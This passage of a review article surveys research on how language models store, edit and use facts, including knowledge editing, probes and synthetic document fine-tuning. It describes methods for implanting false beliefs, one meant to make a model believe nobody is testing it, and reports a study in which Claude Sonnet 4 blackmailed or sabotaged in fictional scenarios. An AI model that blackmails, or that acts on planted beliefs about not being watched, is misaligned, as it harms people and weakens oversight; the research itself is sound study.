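Another possibility is that models learn to combine particular facts only by seeing them combined. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with small GPT-2 and Llama-style models trained from scratch. The training text described 100,000 invented people, including each person's birthday, university, friend and enemy.

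For one group, the text also included sentences that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For the other group, it gave only single facts. Each person's friends and enemies came from that person's own group. After fine-tuning on questions about part of the first group, the models correctly answered up to 99% of single-fact questions about the second group. They answered no more than 2% of two-hop questions about it, which require combining two facts, with any of the nine kinds of extra training text the researchers used. For people in the first group who were left out of the fine-tuning, GPT-2's score on two-hop questions reached 76%.

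Even the 76% may reflect recall more than application. The sentences that helped left out the friend's name and stated the combined fact directly. Sentences that included the name did not help on their own, and accuracy on three-hop questions stayed near 1% throughout. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

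In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues show more precisely what kind of practice matters. They trained an eight-layer model on artificial facts, some of which also appeared in two-hop questions. The model could later answer new two-hop questions if it had practiced the second fact in such questions, even if it had seen the first fact only on its own. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained.

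The difference comes from which layers look up the fact. When this model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers have to find the second fact, which they have never learned to do for a fact seen only on its own. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the upper layers to start from hidden states for such facts, and accuracy improved. Running the same four layers twice also solved the problem, because the second step could then use what the lower layers had learned.

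This account fits several results for larger models. The facts that Dai and colleagues added were new, so the models had never used them as a second step, and the models did badly at chaining. After a first-hop edit, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the second step relies on a native fact, that Rome is in Italy, which the model has probably used in many contexts. After a second-hop edit, the model has to use the edited fact as a second step, which it has never done before. That would help explain why early-layer edits did much better as first hops than as second hops, but not why second-hop edits improved with depth.

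Karmim and colleagues' conclusion that practice is strictly necessary is less clear. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 12.4% of chaining questions about new facts without having seen those facts combined. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but a large pretrained model may also have learned something general about combining facts that a small model trained on invented biographies does not learn.

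### Gradients as a predictor of ripple effects

Researchers have also looked for causes that are specific to edits. An early attempt asked whether an edit spreads to the facts that depend on the same weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured this with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability is a list that gives, for every weight, how much a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the probability. For two facts x and y, each with a question q and an answer a, they calculated

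S(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

There is a simple reason to expect this to work. If training takes a small step of size η along the first gradient, the probability of the second answer changes by about

η × ‖∇P(a_x | q_x)‖ × ‖∇P(a_y | q_y)‖ × S(x, y)

so facts with similar gradients should rise and fall together. ROME and MEMIT make larger changes by a different rule, and they install a new answer, while S uses the old ones. The prediction is therefore only approximate for them.

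After ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B, the correlation between S and success on related RippleEdits questions reached 0.85. The results fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to edits that worked and edits that didn't. A difference between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if S predicts little within either one.

In one knowledge edit, Leonardo DiCaprio becomes a citizen of Syria, so his main language should change to Arabic. Edited models often answered "Syria" when asked for the language. The gradient for "Syria" was closer to the original fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. The models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation are very similar, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. When the researchers edited a fact in English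 and asked about it in Chinese, or the reverse, gradient similarity was close to zero and the edit rarely carried over.

These results suggest that an edit spreads to facts that share weights with the edited fact, whether or not they follow logically from it. Qin and colleagues call this a correlation, not a cause, and they didn't use it to develop a better editing method.

### Old facts behind an edit

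In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (May 2026), Holmov, Youssef and colleagues propose that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in place and produce a signal strong enough to outweigh it. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B with false facts, for example that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. For each model and method, they then trained one mask, a grid of ones and zeros that switches off some of the weights in the edited matrix. They trained each mask on up to 3,000 edits to make the old answers more probable than the new ones while switching off as few weights as possible.

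The masks switched off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the matrix. They reversed 82% to 90% of the edits they were trained on and 68% to 82% of the edits they were not. A mask contains no information about an unseen subject such as Curie, so the old answer must have come from the rest of the model. But the unseen edits used the same ten relations as the training edits, so a mask might have restored some answers just by favoring common ones. By a stricter measure, the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

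Holmov and colleagues then examined how each layer contributed to the answer in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much after ROME as before. Attention in later layers picked up this signal and strongly promoted the new answer, while the later MLPs behaved much as they had for the old fact. The mask removed most of the extra attention and left the MLPs nearly unchanged. Applying the mask before editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

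The evidence for a dominant signal is much clearer in GPT-2 XL than in LLaMA. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answers an average probability of 0.87, while LLaMA gave them only 0.0002. LLaMA would therefore almost never have written the new answers in reply to these prompts, even though they were more probable than the old ones.

He and colleagues report a similar result for GPT-J, where the old answer stayed among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases after an edit. This is weaker evidence, because a plausible answer can rank in the top ten even if the model hasn't stored it as a fact.

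Holmov and colleagues conclude that this is why edits don't reach related questions, but they measured whether edits could be reversed, not how the models answered related questions. If edited models failed on these questions simply because they still used the old fact, they should often give the old answer when they fail. In the samples from RippleEdits, they did so in only a minority of failures. The explanation also may not apply to surface compliance, because the study doesn't cover RLEdit or UltraEdit, which produced the clearest cases of it. The study doesn't cover AlphaEdit either.

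### What a probe shows about knowledge

A March 2026 study of medical triage gives good reason to doubt that finding information inside a model is enough to get the model to use it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient messages to Qwen2.5 7B. Physicians had judged that 144 of the messages described a hazard, and the model's responses flagged 65 of those, or 45.1%.

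The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the physicians' label from the model's hidden states. Its AUROC was 98.2%, so it would score a randomly chosen hazardous message above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues describe the difference between the two figures as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

However, the two figures measure different things. AUROC depends on how well the probe ranks all the messages, while 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model flagged. On accuracy, the probe scored 96.3% and the model's responses 70.3%, a gap of 26 points. The scoring also missed many good responses because it searched for phrases such as "call your doctor". When it also recognized advice to contact the patient's doctor, the share of hazards caught rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

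The probe may also have learned something other than danger. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that only distinguished physician-written messages from patient-written ones would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe also scored 96.4% at the first of the model's 28 layers, before the model had done much processing, so differences in vocabulary may account for much of its success.

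Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of changing the hidden states to correct the model. The table gives the result of each method at its most effective setting. The first method used Steerling-8B, a model built around 33,732 medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen.

| Change to the hidden states | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
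| Turn down concepts related to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Turn up 20 features related to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shift layer 22 toward its average state for detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shift layer 23 in the same way | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing randomly chosen concepts in Steerling worked about as well as changing the relevant ones. Even the best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected, and these figures don't measure whether it caused false alarms on harmless messages. Some of the corrections may only be changes in wording, since about half of Qwen's 79 misses disappeared under the better scoring.

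A probe therefore shows that a hidden state contains information that a classifier can learn to use to predict a label. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, or even that the model has computed the label itself, because the classifier learns the connection from the labels it is trained on. In the triage study, the information may also have come from the message rather than from a fact in the weights. Patching better tests whether the model can use what a hidden state contains, because the model's own later layers have to produce the answer.

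## Getting a model to use a stored fact

A developer can try to get a model to use a fact by putting the fact in the prompt, changing the text the model trains on, or training the model to work through questions differently. Layer-wise training, described in the previous section, acts on hidden states instead, but its gains were small.

### Belief depth

In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues tested how closely an edited fact behaves like a native one, which they call belief depth. A model "believes" a fact in this sense if it behaves as though the fact were true. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods: a persuasive system prompt (instructions the model reads before a conversation), AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning. One of the facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. There were three kinds of test:

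- Use in indirect tasks. The model writes code for a smart oven, describes safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimates what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The estimate depends on the fact through several steps, because temperature affects how long an oven lasts.
- Resistance to challenge. The researchers tell the model that its training included something false, ask it to find the errors in a text that assumes the fact, or have another model argue against the fact for four turns.
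- Internal resemblance to native facts. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones classifies the model's hidden states for the implanted fact.

Prompting and synthetic documents both got the model to use most of the facts in indirect tasks, while AlphaEdit largely failed to. When challenged, the prompted model often retracted the fact, but the model trained on synthetic documents usually did not. Most of the facts from both methods also passed the ordinary probe. The researchers then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, that held 20 false and 20 true implanted facts at once. The table shows the results for synthetic documents on each kind of fact.

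| Kind of false fact | Example | Used in indirect tasks? | Kept under challenge? | Passed the stricter probe as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | Yes | All |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Usually | None |
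| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Sometimes | None |

Plausibility matters a great deal, since the probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well a fact took hold. The results for recent events are the least informative, because the unedited model already gave many answers that fit the false version. The model may still use a fact in its answers even if the stricter probe detects it. Synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this difference.

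The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law also affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to critique a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The model could apply the law without recognizing it as correct, the reverse of the usual gap for native facts. A request for a critique suggests that the text contains an error, so a neutral yes-or-no question might have given a different result.

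Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3 32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and question its own knowledge, but this had almost no effect on whether it accepted the false facts. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Thinking can recover a native fact that a model fails to recall directly, but it evidently does little to correct a false one that the model recalls easily.

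The comparison between methods calls for caution because AlphaEdit takes short facts with a subject and an object. The researchers had to break each detailed description into single-sentence edits, and some of these, such as one about the narrow margin of a vote in Kansas, fit the format badly. Using more rewordings of each sentence didn't help. The result is therefore stronger evidence against AlphaEdit for complicated changes than for simple ones.

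The synthetic documents may also have stated some of the consequences that the tests asked about. One experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the original description, which already included some of the consequences. Using more prompts hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect tasks, so seeing the listed consequences isn't enough to explain the success.

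Generating the documents costs about $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, and the training run costs extra. The model usually starts to treat a fact as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible facts, training repeatedly on a smaller set works about as well as using a larger one. But for one implausible fact, cutting the set from 40,000 to 2,000 documents without reducing the amount of training lowered the belief rate from 80% to 50%.

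The main side effect is that the model brings up the subject unasked. The web pages and tag described earlier make this rarer but don't eliminate it. For example, a model trained on a false account of the drug Relyvrio might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy.

### Training a model to adopt facts from its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with a single one. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked field before each document. They then put a new fact in the field and tested whether the model treated it as something it already knew.

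The belief rate counts an answer only if it uses the fact and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning mentions the field or the prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

The 0.09 understates how well ordinary prompting works, because the measure counts an answer as a failure if it says where the fact came from, and the original model almost always said so when it went along with a fact. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of its answers, and in 8% it did so without citing the prompt. After training on 40 facts with 500 documents each, the figures were 57% and 32%, so the training made the model use supplied facts more often and cite the prompt less often when it did. But these facts were false, and some were absurd, so the original model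 often had good reason to reject them. It should accept true updates more readily.

The method has other limits. When a user repeatedly objected, the model gave up a fact more readily than models trained on synthetic documents about that fact alone. About 90% of answers from the larger Qwen3.6 27B followed the fact, but at most 20% did so without citing the prompt. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behavior, to discourage citing the prompt. This raised the scores, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the field.

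For safety tests, Sutradhar and Roger want models that hold false facts, such as a model that believes nobody is testing it. They don't propose the method for models in public use. In a workplace assistant, naming the source of a fact is usually an advantage, because the user can check it.

### Varied training examples

Someone who needs to train a fact into the weights should vary the examples. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. One training set repeated the same statement in two formats. The other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence of the fact, and contrasts with common knowledge. They then asked the models five types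 of question that the training data didn't contain.

| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does it change between solid and liquid? | It melts below −10°C |
| Paraphrase | What does it do at temperatures under −10°C? | It melts |
| Application | How can a worker turn a solid piece into liquid? | Chill it to under −10°C |
| Composition | Could a vessel made of it hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid? | No, the vessel would melt from the cold |
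| Counterfactual | What does cooling do to it that wouldn't happen to an ordinary metal? | It melts |

The researchers graded each answer twice. The strict grade requires the conclusion the question asks for, while the lenient grade also accepts an answer that only states the fact. A model that replies to the vessel question by saying that Zorvathine melts below −10°C passes the lenient grade but not the strict one. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model states a fact without using it. This difference was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on the repeated statement and 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples.

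The varied examples included consequences, so they could have taught the model some of the answers. But training on 24 varied recall questions and restatements, with no worked applications, also cut the difference, from 27.4 points to 5.4. Training for longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve results on the three types that require using the fact.

This may seem to conflict with Karmim and colleagues' finding that models combine only facts they have practiced combining. But the composition questions are easier in one respect, because they pair a new fact with a familiar native one, such as the fact that liquid nitrogen is very cold.

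Varied examples also reduce forgetting. After the 4-billion-parameter model had learned 20 facts one at a time, its strict accuracy on the first 19 was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. To find out which training mattered, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after all eleven had been taught, in percent.

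| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts trained on repeated statements | Ten later facts trained on varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the model kept the fact depended almost entirely on how it learned later facts. A company could therefore lose a carefully trained update if it trains the next one carelessly. O'Neill and colleagues point out that training on a repeated statement changes the weights more, so varied examples may help partly because they change the weights less.

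Some of the lost facts seem to have remained in the weights. When the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log probability it had gained in training. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a fact the model had learned later. These results fit a failure of recall better than erasure, although the probability of one sentence is weak evidence that the model can still use the fact.

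Even when the training was varied, the model's average score on unrelated mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on 20 facts. Without any of this training, the original model scored 91% on the lenient grade when the fact was in its prompt.

### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

A model can also learn a fact well and still fail to recall it because the question has an unfamiliar form. Jang, Kim and Lee separated learning from recall in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (October 2026). They first trained one copy of a small model, Pythia 410M, on invented capitals written only as statements, and another copy on the same capitals written in five forms, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The table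 shows how often each copy gave the right new capital, in percent.

| Request | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| "X capital:" | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9 | 16.5 |

The copies had learned the new capitals equally well, so the differences must come from the earlier training. Four times as much training on the new capitals left the 0.0% unchanged. The benefit of the five forms depended little on the particular facts used. Two of the requests start with or contain "capital of X" and end in a colon. Earlier training on currencies instead of capitals raised average accuracy on these two to 94.4%, and training on wrong capitals still raised it to 68.1%.

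The benefit was narrow, however. The request that rose from 0.0% to 97.7% differs from one of the five training forms only by a dash. The model still usually failed on the last two requests in the table, which look less like anything in the earlier training.

Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the hidden state just before the answer. When they replaced that state with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy on the request with the dash rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. Rewriting the request to end in "is" raised accuracy to 94.8% and doesn't require access to the model's hidden states.

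The experiments used models with no more than 1.5 billion parameters, and commercial chat models are trained on far more kinds of questions. Even so, a tester should try several forms of a question before concluding that an edit has failed. If a model has stored a fact but doesn't use it, the remedy is to train the model on more forms of request, and the training examples can use facts other than the new one.

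### Training text that calls a claim false

When a developer updates a fact, marking the old one as wrong in the training text might help the model drop it, but can also reinforce it. The models that Davidson and colleagues updated kept confirming the old answer, and no training sentence had denied it. However, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each synthetic document saying that its purpose was to make models believe something false, and the notice weakened belief in only the least plausible facts. Training implanted the other facts even though the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked about them.

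Experiments in 2026 found the same problem, now called negation neglect, with much longer warnings. Researchers trained Qwen3.5 397B on documents about six invented claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter race at the 2024 Olympics. The table shows how often the model's answers agreed with the claims after training.

| Training documents | Answers that agreed with the claim (%) |
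|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4 |
| Same documents, with warnings before and after | 88.6 |
| Warnings that also give the true version | 39.9 |

When the documents with warnings were in the prompt instead, the model agreed with the claims only 15.3% of the time. The model can therefore understand the warnings, and the failure comes from how it learns.

Putting the denial in the sentence itself, by saying that Sheeran did not win, largely solved the problem. Agreement was 0% for one of the two claims tested this way and 7% for the other. Separate warnings probably work less well because they leave the false sentence intact, so the model still learns to predict it. Training a model on answers that denied a claim also made it reject the claim, but it began to accept the claim again when training continued on the documents without those answers.

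For updates, this suggests leaving out old documents instead of labeling them as superseded. If the training text has to mention the old fact, the same sentence should deny it and give the new one.

### Thinking toward unstated consequences

Another drawback of adding more training text is that someone has to anticipate what the model will need to infer. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen tried a more general remedy in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (April 2026). They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash facts about invented categories, equivalent to "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". They then trained it to think through what it knew before answering, rewarding it for correct answers. The questions required it to infer consequences that the training text didn't state, such as the equivalent of "dogs are warm-blooded".

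The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with augmentation, which adds inferences written by a model to the training text. The important test used a second set of categories, whose facts the model learned without added inferences or practice in thinking about them. On this set, augmentation was no better than ordinary fine-tuning, while thinking helped about as much as it had on the first set. On questions that combined two facts, the thinking model did nearly as well as a model with all the training text in its prompt.

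Thinking was much less effective when a question required reversing a single fact. The researchers tested this with the invented celebrities from the reversal curse study. In one question, the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It went through names it had learned, recalled the description of each one, and stopped when it found a match. This works because the model only has to recall facts in the direction it learned them.

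The search is slow, though, and it fails if the right name never comes up or the model misremembers a description. The researchers had also trained the model to produce random names from the list, which made the search possible. Accuracy on a single attempt was still low, well below that of a model with the text in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning failed completely, even with 16 attempts.

The remedy therefore suits facts that a model can recall but doesn't combine. It requires additional training and makes every answer slower. It also can't protect against a wrong fact, since careful reasoning from an outdated policy will still lead to an outdated conclusion.

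Before models commonly had such training, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) got a similar effect from the prompt alone. In their method, *RippleCOT*, the prompt contains the edited fact and five worked examples in which a new fact leads step by step to an answer. On MQuAKE's invented changes, Vicuna 7B scored 20.6% with only the new fact, 20.0% with an added instruction to think step by step, and 87.3% with the worked examples. Adding the instruction alone lowered the score in four of six comparisons across models and benchmarks. The examples came from MQuAKE itself, so the model may have learned the benchmark's question patterns from them as well as how to apply an edit.

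### Principles of conduct

*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), suggests that for principles of conduct, as for facts, varied material and explanations carry over better than repetition of the desired output. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar situations lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best set of similar situations, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and that model also did better on a broader assessment. In separate experiments, training on documents about Anthropic's written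 principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The comparison with facts is loose, because a lower rate of misconduct doesn't show that the model recalled a principle and applied it.

### Choosing a method for one company policy

Suppose a company lets employees book trips costing up to $1,000 without a manager's approval, and lowers the limit to $500 on March 1. An AI assistant answers travel questions and makes bookings. The table compares ways to update the assistant.

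| Method | In its favor | Cost | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the policy in the prompt | The company can change it at once, and employees can check the source | A longer prompt for each travel request | The assistant gets an old version or overlooks a detail |
| Edit the weights with AlphaEdit | It is quick and needs no long prompt | Access to the weights, and tests for damage | The assistant states the new limit but books under the old one |
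| Train on varied synthetic documents | The assistant can use the policy when it isn't in the prompt | Thousands of documents and a training run for each change | The assistant brings up the limit unnecessarily, or a later update displaces it |
| Train the assistant to think through consequences | It helps with many policies at once | Specialized training and slower answers | The assistant reasons correctly from the old limit |

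The company should put the policy in the prompt and use an existing reasoning model. Edits made in the prompt also did better than edits to the weights on the RippleEdits benchmark, and a policy that may change again next year isn't worth a training run.

The prompt should contain the current travel policy and nothing else about travel. Feng and colleagues found that a small model used far fewer of the facts it needed when its prompt listed hundreds. Gu and colleagues found that a passage supporting an old answer could undo an edit. The prompt should also explain how to apply the limit, for example by saying that it covers the total cost of a trip. Statements like this improved every model's results in the Korean benchmark by Kim and colleagues.

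Training would make sense only if the assistant had to work without the policy in its prompt. In that case, the company should train it on varied documents that leave out the old policy, and test its other abilities before and after training.

Before relying on the assistant, the company should ask questions like these, with the prompt set up as it will be in use.

| What it tests | Question or request after March 1 | Correct response |
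|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Is the limit for booking without approval $500 or $1,000? | $500 |
| Recognition | Is the limit $750? | No |
| Recall | How much can I spend on a trip before I need approval? | $500 |
| Recall, in another form | Trip approval limit: | $500 |
| Application | Book me a $700 trip to Denver | Ask for approval first |
| Application | Book me a $300 trip to Denver | Book it |
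| Application in two steps | My flight is $350 and my hotel is $250. Can I book now? | No, because the total is $600 |
| Application to the past | I booked a $700 trip in February without approval. Was that allowed? | Yes, under the old limit |

When the policy is in the prompt, the recognition and recall questions test whether the assistant finds the right text, not what its weights contain. The $700 trip is the most important application test because the old and new policies require different responses, whereas a $1,200 trip would need approval under both. The $300 trip shows whether the assistant asks for approval every time.

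The company should also repeat the $700 request after an employee insists that the limit is still $1,000, and again with the old policy included in the prompt, as could happen by mistake. If the assistant answers the direct questions correctly but mishandles the trips, the company should clarify the instructions for applying the limit, because training the assistant on the number again would not address that problem.

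A few correct bookings are weak evidence that an assistant is reliable. An assistant that mishandled 5% of requests would still have about a 5% chance of getting 60 independent requests right (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so 60 varied requests without an error would be reasonable evidence that the failure rate on similar requests is below 5%. If that rate is still too high, the booking software should check the price itself, since comparing a price with $500 doesn't require a language model.
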